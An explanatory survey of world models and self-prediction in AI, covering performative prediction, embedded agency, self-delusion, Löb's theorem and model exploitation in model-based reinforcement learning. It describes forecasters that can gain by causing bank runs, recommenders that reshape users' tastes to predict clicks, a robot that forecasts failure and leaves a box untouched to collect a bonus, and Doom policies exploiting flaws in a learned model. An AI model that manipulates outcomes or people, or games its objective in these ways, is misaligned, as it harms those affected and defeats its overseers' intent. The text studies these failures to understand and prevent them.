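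Designers prevent total collapse by adding a requirement that constant codes can't meet. For example, the training objective can penalise any number in the code that varies too little from picture to picture, or any two numbers that always vary together. Another common method takes the target codes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training can't directly change to make the codes easier to predict. Designers can also train the encoder so that its codes predict something outside its control, such as the reward.

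*LeJEPA* (2025) replaces several such tricks with the single requirement that the codes for all the pictures follow a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in every direction. Identical codes have no spread, so they violate this requirement. To test the codes, the researchers trained a linear classifier to name the object in each picture while the encoder was still learning. With two large networks, the classifier was right 77.1% and 78.5% of the time on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories. A collapsed encoder would have scored about 0.1%. Training was stable even for a network with 1.8 billion parameters.

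These results are strong evidence against collapse, but they come from naming objects in still pictures. A robot also needs its codes to record what its actions change. If a digital clock is visible behind the table, codes that record only the time would vary a great deal and be perfectly predictable, yet contain nothing about the box. Requiring many independent numbers in the code makes this less likely, because the time alone can't supply them all, but it doesn't ensure that the code records the grip.

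### Forecasts that make themselves true

A model that cannot act directly can still change the world if people act on its predictions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong in hindsight. A forecast of a bank run can instead cause the run, because customers who read it have a reason to withdraw their money first.

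Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of a run is below 50%, and a run then happens 5% of the time. If the published chance is 50% or more, they panic, and a run happens 95% of the time. A forecast of either 5% or 95% is therefore correct once published. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a forecast performatively stable. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the data that a stable predictor brings about can't refute it.

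A common measure of accuracy is log loss, −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The expected loss is

0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20

for both forecasts. Accuracy alone therefore gives the predictor no reason to prefer the forecast that spares the bank. If panic instead caused a run 99% of the time, a forecast of 99% would have an expected loss of only 0.06, and a predictor that chose its forecasts for their accuracy would cause the run.

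Demski (2019), in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, uses a story about a prediction machine to ask whether such a system would come to steer events through its answers. In a response, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell doubts that the machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Whether it would depends largely on how people train it.

### Landing on a stable point and seeking one

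Ordinary supervised training moves the forecast towards each recorded outcome without accounting for the forecast's effect on that outcome. If the machine first forecasts a 30% chance of a bank run, customers stay calm, runs happen 5% of the time, and training moves the forecast to 5%. If it first forecasts 60%, customers panic, runs happen 99% of the time, and training moves the forecast to 99%. Both forecasts are stable, and the starting forecast determines which one training reaches, even though training does not search for a stable point.

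To seek the 99% forecast, the machine has to compare what would happen after forecasting 99% with what would happen after forecasting 5%. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes this difference in general terms, as one between stability and optimality. Stability concerns how well a predictor does on the data it has brought about, while optimality also requires a comparison with the data other predictions would have brought about.

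The difference also appears in the slope that training follows. Let q be the forecast, r(q) the resulting chance of a run, and L the expected loss. If r changes smoothly with q, the full slope is

dL/dq = ∂L/∂q + (∂L/∂r) · r′(q).

Supervised training uses only ∂L/∂q, which is zero when the forecast is correct. Reinforcement learning uses the full gradient, including the term for the forecast's effect on the outcome, if the machine can try different forecasts and is rewarded for its score after publication. That term rewards the machine for making the outcome easier to predict. A machine that plans its answers using a model of how readers will react has the same incentive, however it learned the model.

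A machine that seeks a low loss may not be accurate. Suppose a coin's chance of heads depends on the published forecast, q, and equals 0.5 + 0.8 × (q − 0.5). Supervised training that starts from a forecast of 60% moves it to 58%, then 56.4%, and eventually to 50%. The 50% forecast is correct, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest any forecast can have. A forecast of 100% produces heads 90% of the time, so it is wrong by ten percentage points, yet its average squared error is only 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that methods for finding stable points, such as the 50% forecast here, can converge on the forecast with the highest loss.

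Supervised training of the machine itself doesn't always remove the incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a content recommender judged by how well it predicts users' clicks. It can do better by learning users' tastes, or by changing those tastes or the mix of users so that clicks become easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive to make such changes hidden if the system doesn't act on it, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it.

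For example, suppose a company trains twenty versions of the system, each on its own group of users. Nineteen learn what their users like and predict 70% of clicks correctly. The twentieth happens to make its users interested only in cat videos and predicts 90%. None of the versions had the goal of changing its users. But if the company copies the version with the best score and repeats the process, it selects for versions that change their users. The experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* used meta-learning, a similar outer training loop, to reveal incentives for such changes.

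*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* extends the idea to language models. It defines an action as a belief that is more likely to come true when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water", and suggests that language models act by making their own predictions come true. This may describe some of their behaviour, but training on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward a model for influencing what it predicts, because the model can't change that text. Later training on the results of the model's own outputs could reward such influence.

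### Changing how forecasts are scored

Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster with no influence over the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. This property doesn't make a forecaster neutral between self-fulfilling forecasts. When a forecast of p makes itself true, its expected log loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

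which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The rule therefore favours forecasts that make events more certain. No other strictly proper rule avoids the problem entirely, because the expected score for a correct forecast must curve as p changes, and so can't be the same for every p.

A designer can still choose which forecasts the rule favours. Suppose the bank's machine has a bonus of 1 subtracted from its loss whenever there is no run. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so a machine without influence would still report its true belief. For a machine with influence, the expected loss is now 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75 at a forecast of 5%, and 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 at 99%, so it does better with the forecast that keeps customers calm. But the designer would have to decide which outcome is better for every question on which a forecast might influence events.

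Another remedy is to withhold a few forecasts at random and train the machine only on its scores for those. It can't improve its score by frightening customers, as long as its published answers to other questions don't affect the bank. The drawback is that it learns to predict what would happen without a forecast. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, the machine publishes 20%, the customers stay calm, and the real chance falls to 5%.

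## Arguments about agents that appear in their own model

A forecaster whose forecast can start a bank run has to account for its own influence. An agent has the same difficulty with all its decisions, because they are events in the world it is trying to predict. A complete world model for the robot arm would include the box, the table, the camera, the arm itself and the computer that runs the model.

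### A model too big for its owner

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his mind. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials as it, and can change herself. The survey calls agents like Emmy embedded and agents like Alexei dualistic. AIXI, the theoretical agent in Ring and Orseau's work, is dualistic because it isn't computable and therefore can't be part of any of the computable environments it considers.

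An embedded agent's model must be incomplete because the agent's memory has fewer possible states than the world that contains it. If a robot's memory has n bits, it can be in 2ⁿ states, while the memory and a single light switch together can be in 2ⁿ⁺¹. The robot can still store a full copy of its own program, since the program may take up only a small part of the memory. But running the program may be the only way for the robot to find out what it will decide.

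Every practical world model leaves things out, so the robot is no worse off in practice than before, but it loses mathematical guarantees. Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Many results about it assume realizability, which means that the true environment is on the list, but an embedded agent can't include its true environment among its hypotheses.

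The agent is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1,000, its total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long it runs. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head favours one hypothesis and each tail favours the other by the same factor, so the agent's confidence swings between them forever. Its estimates of hidden variables can also be bad, which is a problem for goals that refer to those variables, like Hibbard's. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, all assume realizability.

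Self-reference can make an accurate model impossible, even with unlimited memory. Suppose someone must map a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Every possible map will be wrong. Self-reference doesn't always prevent accuracy, since a self-fulfilling forecast becomes correct once it is published.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

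An agent's model can also be wrong about what the agent's own last action reveals, which is a much simpler matter than the agent's whole mind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

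The model predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once the expert has opened a box, it predicts a prize. Now the model has to play by itself. It picks a box by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the model treats its pick as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

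P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

In this formula, 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model now assigns probability 1 to getting the prize, and would also have done so if the coin had picked box 2.

The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(a). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain interventions with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing that a sprinkler is on tells an observer something about the season, but somebody who turns it on herself learns nothing about the season. In the same way, a coin toss says nothing about where the prize is:

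P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½,

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the first calculation a self-delusion. More records of the expert won't correct it, because the model already predicts them as well as possible without knowing θ. Choosing between the calculations requires knowing what causes what. The first calculation would be right if opening a box made the prize appear in it.

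The same gap in the records can mislead a planner that never imitates anyone. Suppose a human operator weighs each box before the recording starts, then uses a quick grip for light boxes and a slow grip for heavy ones. Neither grip slips in the records. A world model fitted to these records predicts that the quick grip will hold any box, so a robot planning for speed will use it on a heavy box and drop it. More recordings of the operator would only confirm this false transition model, but the robot's own attempts would correct it.

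Ortega and colleagues also tested the two calculations on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, rather than any particular other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3. Together, these updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that an arm is the best one after it fails to pay.

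The model that made this mistake settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one run of twenty rounds, it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times, although only five of those pulls gave a reward. In all three runs with interventions, the model pulled the best arm at least four times in the last five rounds. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure the effect, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

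The size of the effect depends on how much the observations reveal. If the robot can weigh the boxes too, it has the same information the operator had, and the two calculations agree. Delusion is worst when the hidden fact matters, the observations reveal little about it and the agent can't gather more information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the text it was trained on, people who named an author usually knew who the author was. The model may therefore treat the name in its own answer as evidence and keep answering "Maxwell".

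### Training on one's own actions

One solution is to have the expert available during training. The model chooses its own actions, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, shows what he would have done at each point. The model learns to predict the expert's choice from a history that contains its own actions, so it learns that those actions carry no information about the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to do this with only a fixed set of recordings.

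Douglas and colleagues show that an agent can do without the expert if it trains on its own actions and their real results. They built a game with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random each time. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, first trained on records of experts who always knew the full code. It could learn at most the ten fixed settings from these records. It then played by itself and trained on its own games, with the failures labelled as such.

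The researchers measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. The extra training reduced this divergence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of games the model solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training therefore removed most of the model's false confidence without giving it the missing code. A model that never saw an expert solved 0.05% of games.

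They also describe a related mistake, in which the model misjudges its own future competence. In a card game of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then acts by predicting what a winning player would do. Among random players, a diamond start leads to a win 1/4 of the time and a heart start 1/2 of the time, so the model starts with a diamond in only

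(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

of its games. Yet after a diamond it would always play two more and win. Its prediction is right about the random players but wrong about itself.

If the model trains on its own winning games, the share that start with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches the best policy in any finite game of this type, provided the original players sometimes try every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counting as half a win. Their measure of the mismatch fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the theory because a decrease is guaranteed only in the limit.

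These games are small, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. They suggest that the usual training of AI assistants on ratings of their own outputs may already reduce both mistakes.

### Proving that the worse choice is better

In the padlock game, the agent misread an action it had already taken. The five-and-ten problem concerns an agent that reasons about an action before taking it. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and that it will receive whichever note it takes. Under a reasonable-looking rule from *Embedded Agency*, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

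Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". One would expect P to have no proof.

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
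4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this, since it knows its own program.
5. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is to compare its options using a logical "if", which doesn't describe what would happen if it acted differently. A similar problem arises with probabilities. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, calculating the expected payoff of taking the $10 requires dividing by a probability of zero, so its beliefs don't determine an answer.

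The agent takes the $10 only when its search fails, so the rule may seem designed to produce the mistake. An agent that instead acts on the first proof it finds about both options, starting with the shortest, does take the $10 here. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a longer, more complicated description of the same world lengthens the legitimate proofs and hardly affects the misleading one, so the misleading proof may come first.

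Slight uncertainty about what it will do does not help the agent much either. Suppose it almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect turning right to lead to disaster, only because a damaged agent is likely to do other harmful things.

A more promising remedy forces the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it takes the $10 in 1% of its trials, it will learn what the $10 pays. However, an unpredictable action can have different results from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might overlook a tendency to steal rarely and at random, but would reject an applicant who planned to steal. An agent that learned from its random thefts would therefore overestimate how well planned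 theft would turn out.

The robot's world model avoids the logical trap because it takes the action as an input and doesn't have to predict which action the robot will choose. The model may still underrate a good grip, but trying that grip once would expose the error. The statement about the $10, by contrast, stays true as long as the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to argue that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would happen if an agent did something it knows it won't do. They don't expect intelligent machines to fall into the trap.

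### Why a reasoner can't vouch for itself

Löb's theorem also limits how far a reasoner can trust its own proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim in mathematics. If a system could prove the harmless-looking sentence "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. So a system that proves only truths can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can also prove P.

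The explanation uses a sentence L that refers to itself, "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

1. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. From L and the fact that L has a proof, it can prove P. So if L has a proof, P has one too.
3. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
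4. That is exactly what L says, so the system has just proved L. It therefore knows that L has a proof, and P follows.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes how this limits a machine that may act only on what it has proved. If another machine reports that it has proved the required statement in the same system, the first machine can conclude that a proof exists, but not that the statement is true. It has to see the proof line by line. The same problem arises if the first machine has itself found a short argument that a proof exists, but the proof is too long to write out.

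*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what Löb's theorem implies for agents that build or become other agents. An agent "tiles" if it approves of creating agents much like itself. Suppose the robot may install a new planner only if it can prove that the planner will never drop a box. The new planner takes only actions it has proved safe, so the robot can prove that each of those actions has a proof of safety. But to conclude that the actions are safe, the robot must trust those proofs, which Löb's theorem prevents if the old and new planners use the same proof system.

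The robot can't check all of a new planner's actions in advance, because a useful planner will meet situations that the robot can't foresee. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that an agent can trust only an agent with a strictly weaker reasoning system. Each new planner would therefore have to be able to prove less than the last. The same limit applies to the robot's trust in its future self.

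Having an agent simply trust its later versions can also be dangerous. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it has proved that a later version will do it, and every later version reasons the same way.

The difficulty also affects standard theories of rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this. The obstacle is less direct for a learned agent. A robot that picks the plan with the highest predicted return doesn't need a proof to act, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from installing a new planner, but the theorem also gives it no good reason to trust that planner.

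### Giving up some certainty

Some proposed ways around these paradoxes replace proof with something weaker. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it encounters new arguments. If it learned that there was a good argument for a large value of X, it could raise its estimate of X without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because the reasoner can later withdraw an estimate, but the paper presents such self-trust as plausible rather than proved.

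Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. They first prove that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

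An agent that makes decisions one at a time has to trust itself, and that trust can fail. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it chose and then presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, the expected value of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. Both selves may reason this way and get $5 instead of $10. To prove that the agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such coordination failures don't occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as sketches.

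Reflective oracles deal with prediction rather than trust. If two rock-paper-scissors players each simulate the other, each simulation contains another, and neither finishes. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a reflective oracle, which determines whether a program will output 1 with a probability above a given p, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

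That exception removes the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite of the answer. A firm "yes" or "no" would be wrong, but if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, the case where a random answer is allowed. Players with such an oracle can each give some probability to the other's real strategy, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as a very general solution to a long-standing problem in game theory. No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle, though, so it doesn't show how the robot could fit a model of itself into its memory.

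### What would make an agent prefer consistency

Of these arguments, only the one about self-delusion includes measurements from trained networks. The five-and-ten problem and the limits on self-trust are results about idealised reasoners that act on proofs, so they apply to a learned agent only to the extent that it reasons the same way.

None of the three arguments implies that an agent that models itself will come to prefer consistency to truth. The model in the prize-or-frog game is overconfident, but it isn't rewarded for having its prediction confirmed. The agent with the two notes still wants the most money, and the agent that can't trust its successor is too cautious, not too satisfied with its own beliefs. A preference for consistency requires two further assumptions. The agent's objective, or the process that trained it, must reward agreement between its predictions and what it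 then does or observes, and the agent must be able to produce that agreement by changing its behaviour instead of improving its model.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for lifting a box and a bonus b for correctly forecasting whether it will succeed. When it tries, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it forecasts success and tries, it earns 0.6 × (1 + b) on average. If it forecasts failure and leaves the box on the table, it earns b for certain. When b is 1, trying earns 1.2 on average and leaving the box earns 1, so the robot tries. When b exceeds 1.5, the robot earns more by forecasting failure and leaving the box. Selecting robots for how well they forecast their own results could create the same pressure, as in the example of the content recommender.

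## Experiments in simulated control

Theorems about planning in a false model limit how much an agent can lose, but a designer can't use them to work out how much it will actually lose. Researchers usually measure this in simulators, such as video games or physics programs that calculate how a jointed robot moves. They treat the simulator as the real environment, fit a world model to records from it, use the model to train a policy, and then run the policy in both. Because they can repeat a run thousands of times, they can measure the gap between imagined and real return almost exactly.

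### How a policy cheated at Doom

In an early and often cited experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained policies to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a game. A policy trained at a low temperature, which adds little randomness to the model, performed almost perfectly in the model but no better than chance in the actual game. A policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived an average of 1,092 steps in the actual game, where 750 counts as solving the task.

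Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy was a simple formula with 1,088 parameters, but its inputs included the predictor's internal memory of the imagined game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, which makes it easier to find tricks such as movements that put out imagined fireballs. Dharna and colleagues describe such an agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

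Added randomness helped in two ways. The predictor gives several possible next frames, each with a probability, and the temperature determines how often the imagined game uses the less likely ones. The usual method replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/temperature). If a monster has a 5% chance of firing, that chance rises to about 7% at a temperature of 1.15 but falls below one in a trillion at 0.10. At the low setting, the policy therefore never had to dodge anything. Randomness also makes loopholes less reliable, because a trick that needs ten exact movements in a row fails if the imagined game responds differently to one of them.

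Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the policy took fewer risks but didn't survive as long in the actual game as it did at 1.15. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports that policies that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the actual game, but the scores support this only up to 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by testing policies in the actual game, because scores in the imagined game were highest at 0.10.

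### Several models and short rollouts

A policy can exploit a network's errors most easily when that network makes all the predictions. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) therefore trained an ensemble of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about situations where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. At each step of an imagined rollout, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction. The researchers also checked the policy in every network separately, and went back to collecting real data once the policy stopped improving in enough of them.

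If one of five networks predicts that a sideways swipe makes the box jump into the robot's hand, for a reward of 1, and the other four predict a reward of 0, the swipe's average predicted reward is 0.2. The robot therefore chooses an ordinary grip, for which all five predict 0.6. Kurutach and colleagues found that training with a single network was unstable because the policy moved into regions with too little data. With an ensemble, the agent learned simulated movement tasks from far fewer real steps than model-free methods needed.

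An ensemble doesn't help when all its members make the same error. For example, any network trained on the human operator's records may learn the false prediction about the quick grip.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limited how far model errors could build up by keeping imagined rollouts short. Its method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a state the agent reached in a real run and imagines only a few steps from there. A value function estimates the rewards after that. The agent can therefore learn about step 500 of a run without the model having to predict all the steps leading up to it, as it would if every rollout began where a real run begins. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

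"When to Trust Your Model", which introduced MBPO, derived a worst-case bound that favoured not using the model at all. It justified short rollouts only after measuring how slowly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. MBPO also uses an ensemble of models, and later methods usually combine ensembles with short rollouts.

### Better predictions without better control

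Designers often judge a world model by its average prediction error on recorded data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared this measure with how well agents performed when they planned with the models. Models that predicted more accurately did not reliably lead to better control. The researchers also altered a model of a cart balancing a pole so that the planner did much worse, while the model's accuracy on recorded data hardly changed.

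The mismatch arises because training weights all records equally, while a planner depends heavily on a few of them, such as a robot's records of gripping. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to records near the path a good controller would take. This helped on the cart-pole task, but it requires some idea of that path before the agent has learned to follow it.

MuZero should suffer less from this mismatch, because its model learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's choices instead of pictures, an approach close to value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far such a model remains accurate. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with those the environment gave.

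The models' predictions for an agent's own behaviour were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the limit of the test (5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other tasks). He et al. also ranked every possible series of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely series. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agent learned later. Such errors can make a good policy look bad or a bad one look good, which limits how much an agent can improve by planning.

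MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions that its policy already considers likely. At each simulated choice, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's average value in the search so far, P is its probability under the learned policy, N is the number of simulations from that state, n is the number that tried this action, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the robot can choose between a grip with a value of 0.8 and the misleading swipe, and the search counts an untried action as worth 0. If both have a probability of 50%, the search tries the swipe after simulating the grip three times. If the swipe has a probability of 1%, the search simulates the grip more than 3,000 times first. A search with a few hundred simulations therefore never discovers that the model overrates the swipe.

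He et al. removed this preference by giving all actions the same probability. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than planning with the true environment. When they restored the preference, planning improved on the learned policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. The test was harder than MuZero's normal use because they replaced its value estimates with random rollouts in the model to isolate the model's contribution. The results show that a successful agent's model can be accurate mainly for actions the agent already tends to take.

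### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent that keeps acting can correct some of these errors by collecting new data, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed set of records. A hospital, for example, may want to learn a treatment policy from old patient files without trying untested policies on patients. If the model overestimates the benefit of a treatment that doctors never tried, the files contain no outcomes that would reveal the error.

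Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, make the agent avoid states and actions about which an ensemble is uncertain. MOPO trains the policy on a reduced reward,

r − λ · u(s, a),

where r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty and λ determines how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 1, and the robot's model predicts a reward of 1 for the swipe with an uncertainty of 0.8, and 0.6 for the grip with an uncertainty of 0.1. After the penalty, the swipe is worth 0.2 and the grip 0.5.

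MOPO measures uncertainty by the largest noise that any network in the ensemble predicts. MOReL uses the largest disagreement between any two networks, and if that disagreement exceeds a threshold, it ends the imagined run with a large penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that this allows MOReL to use rollouts of up to 500 steps, while MOPO typically uses 1 to 5.

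Researchers often test such methods on D4RL, a collection of records from simulated robots, where a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert policy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on 12 of its datasets, which cover a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. MOPO averages about 70, while imitating the recorded actions averages about 36. Penalties for uncertainty therefore work well on this benchmark, and most researchers took this as evidence that model errors had been the obstacle.

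### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. If model errors were the only obstacle, performance should have improved. They used MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and compared it with their own method, RAVL.

| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
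|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Giving MOBILE a perfect model hardly changed its score on the other two half-cheetah datasets, but cut it by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets tested.

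The cause lies in how the agent learns values from short rollouts. After each imagined step from a state s to a state s′, the Bellman update moves the agent's estimate for s towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent's policy would take in s′. Suppose rollouts last five steps, and the robot needs at least five steps to get from any recorded state to a certain position at the far edge of the table. That position can then appear only at the end of a rollout. The agent uses its value to update the state before it, but never updates the position's own value, because no rollout continues from there. If the network guesses 50 and the correct value is 10, every path to the table's edge looks far too good.

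Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states. The policy learns to move toward them because their estimated values are too high. The errors can then compound, because a network that raises its estimate for one state tends to raise it for similar states. In the walker task, value estimates eventually exceeded 10 billion. Exploiting the model's rewards can't explain this, since the agent received an average reward of about 4 per step in both the learned model and the true simulator. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 4 per step forever has a discounted value of only 400.

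A simpler experiment tested the explanation directly. An agent moved around a plane with known dynamics and trained on rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed as it began heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state and ignoring the reward. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, the agent learned the task. These corrections affected only 0.4% of the states it encountered during training.

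RAVL applies a practical version of this correction. It trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate for the next state. The value functions agree about states that rollouts often visit but disagree about edge-of-reach states, so taking the lowest estimate mainly reduces the values of those edge-of-reach states. RAVL also performed well with learned models, although it didn't penalise uncertainty about the dynamics.

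A penalty for model uncertainty can have a similar effect by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the model is uncertain. With perfect dynamics the uncertainty is zero, so the penalty disappears and the false values remain. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately with disagreement among RAVL's value functions on three datasets, with coefficients of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. The accidental effect therefore probably explains part of the penalty's success, but perhaps not all.

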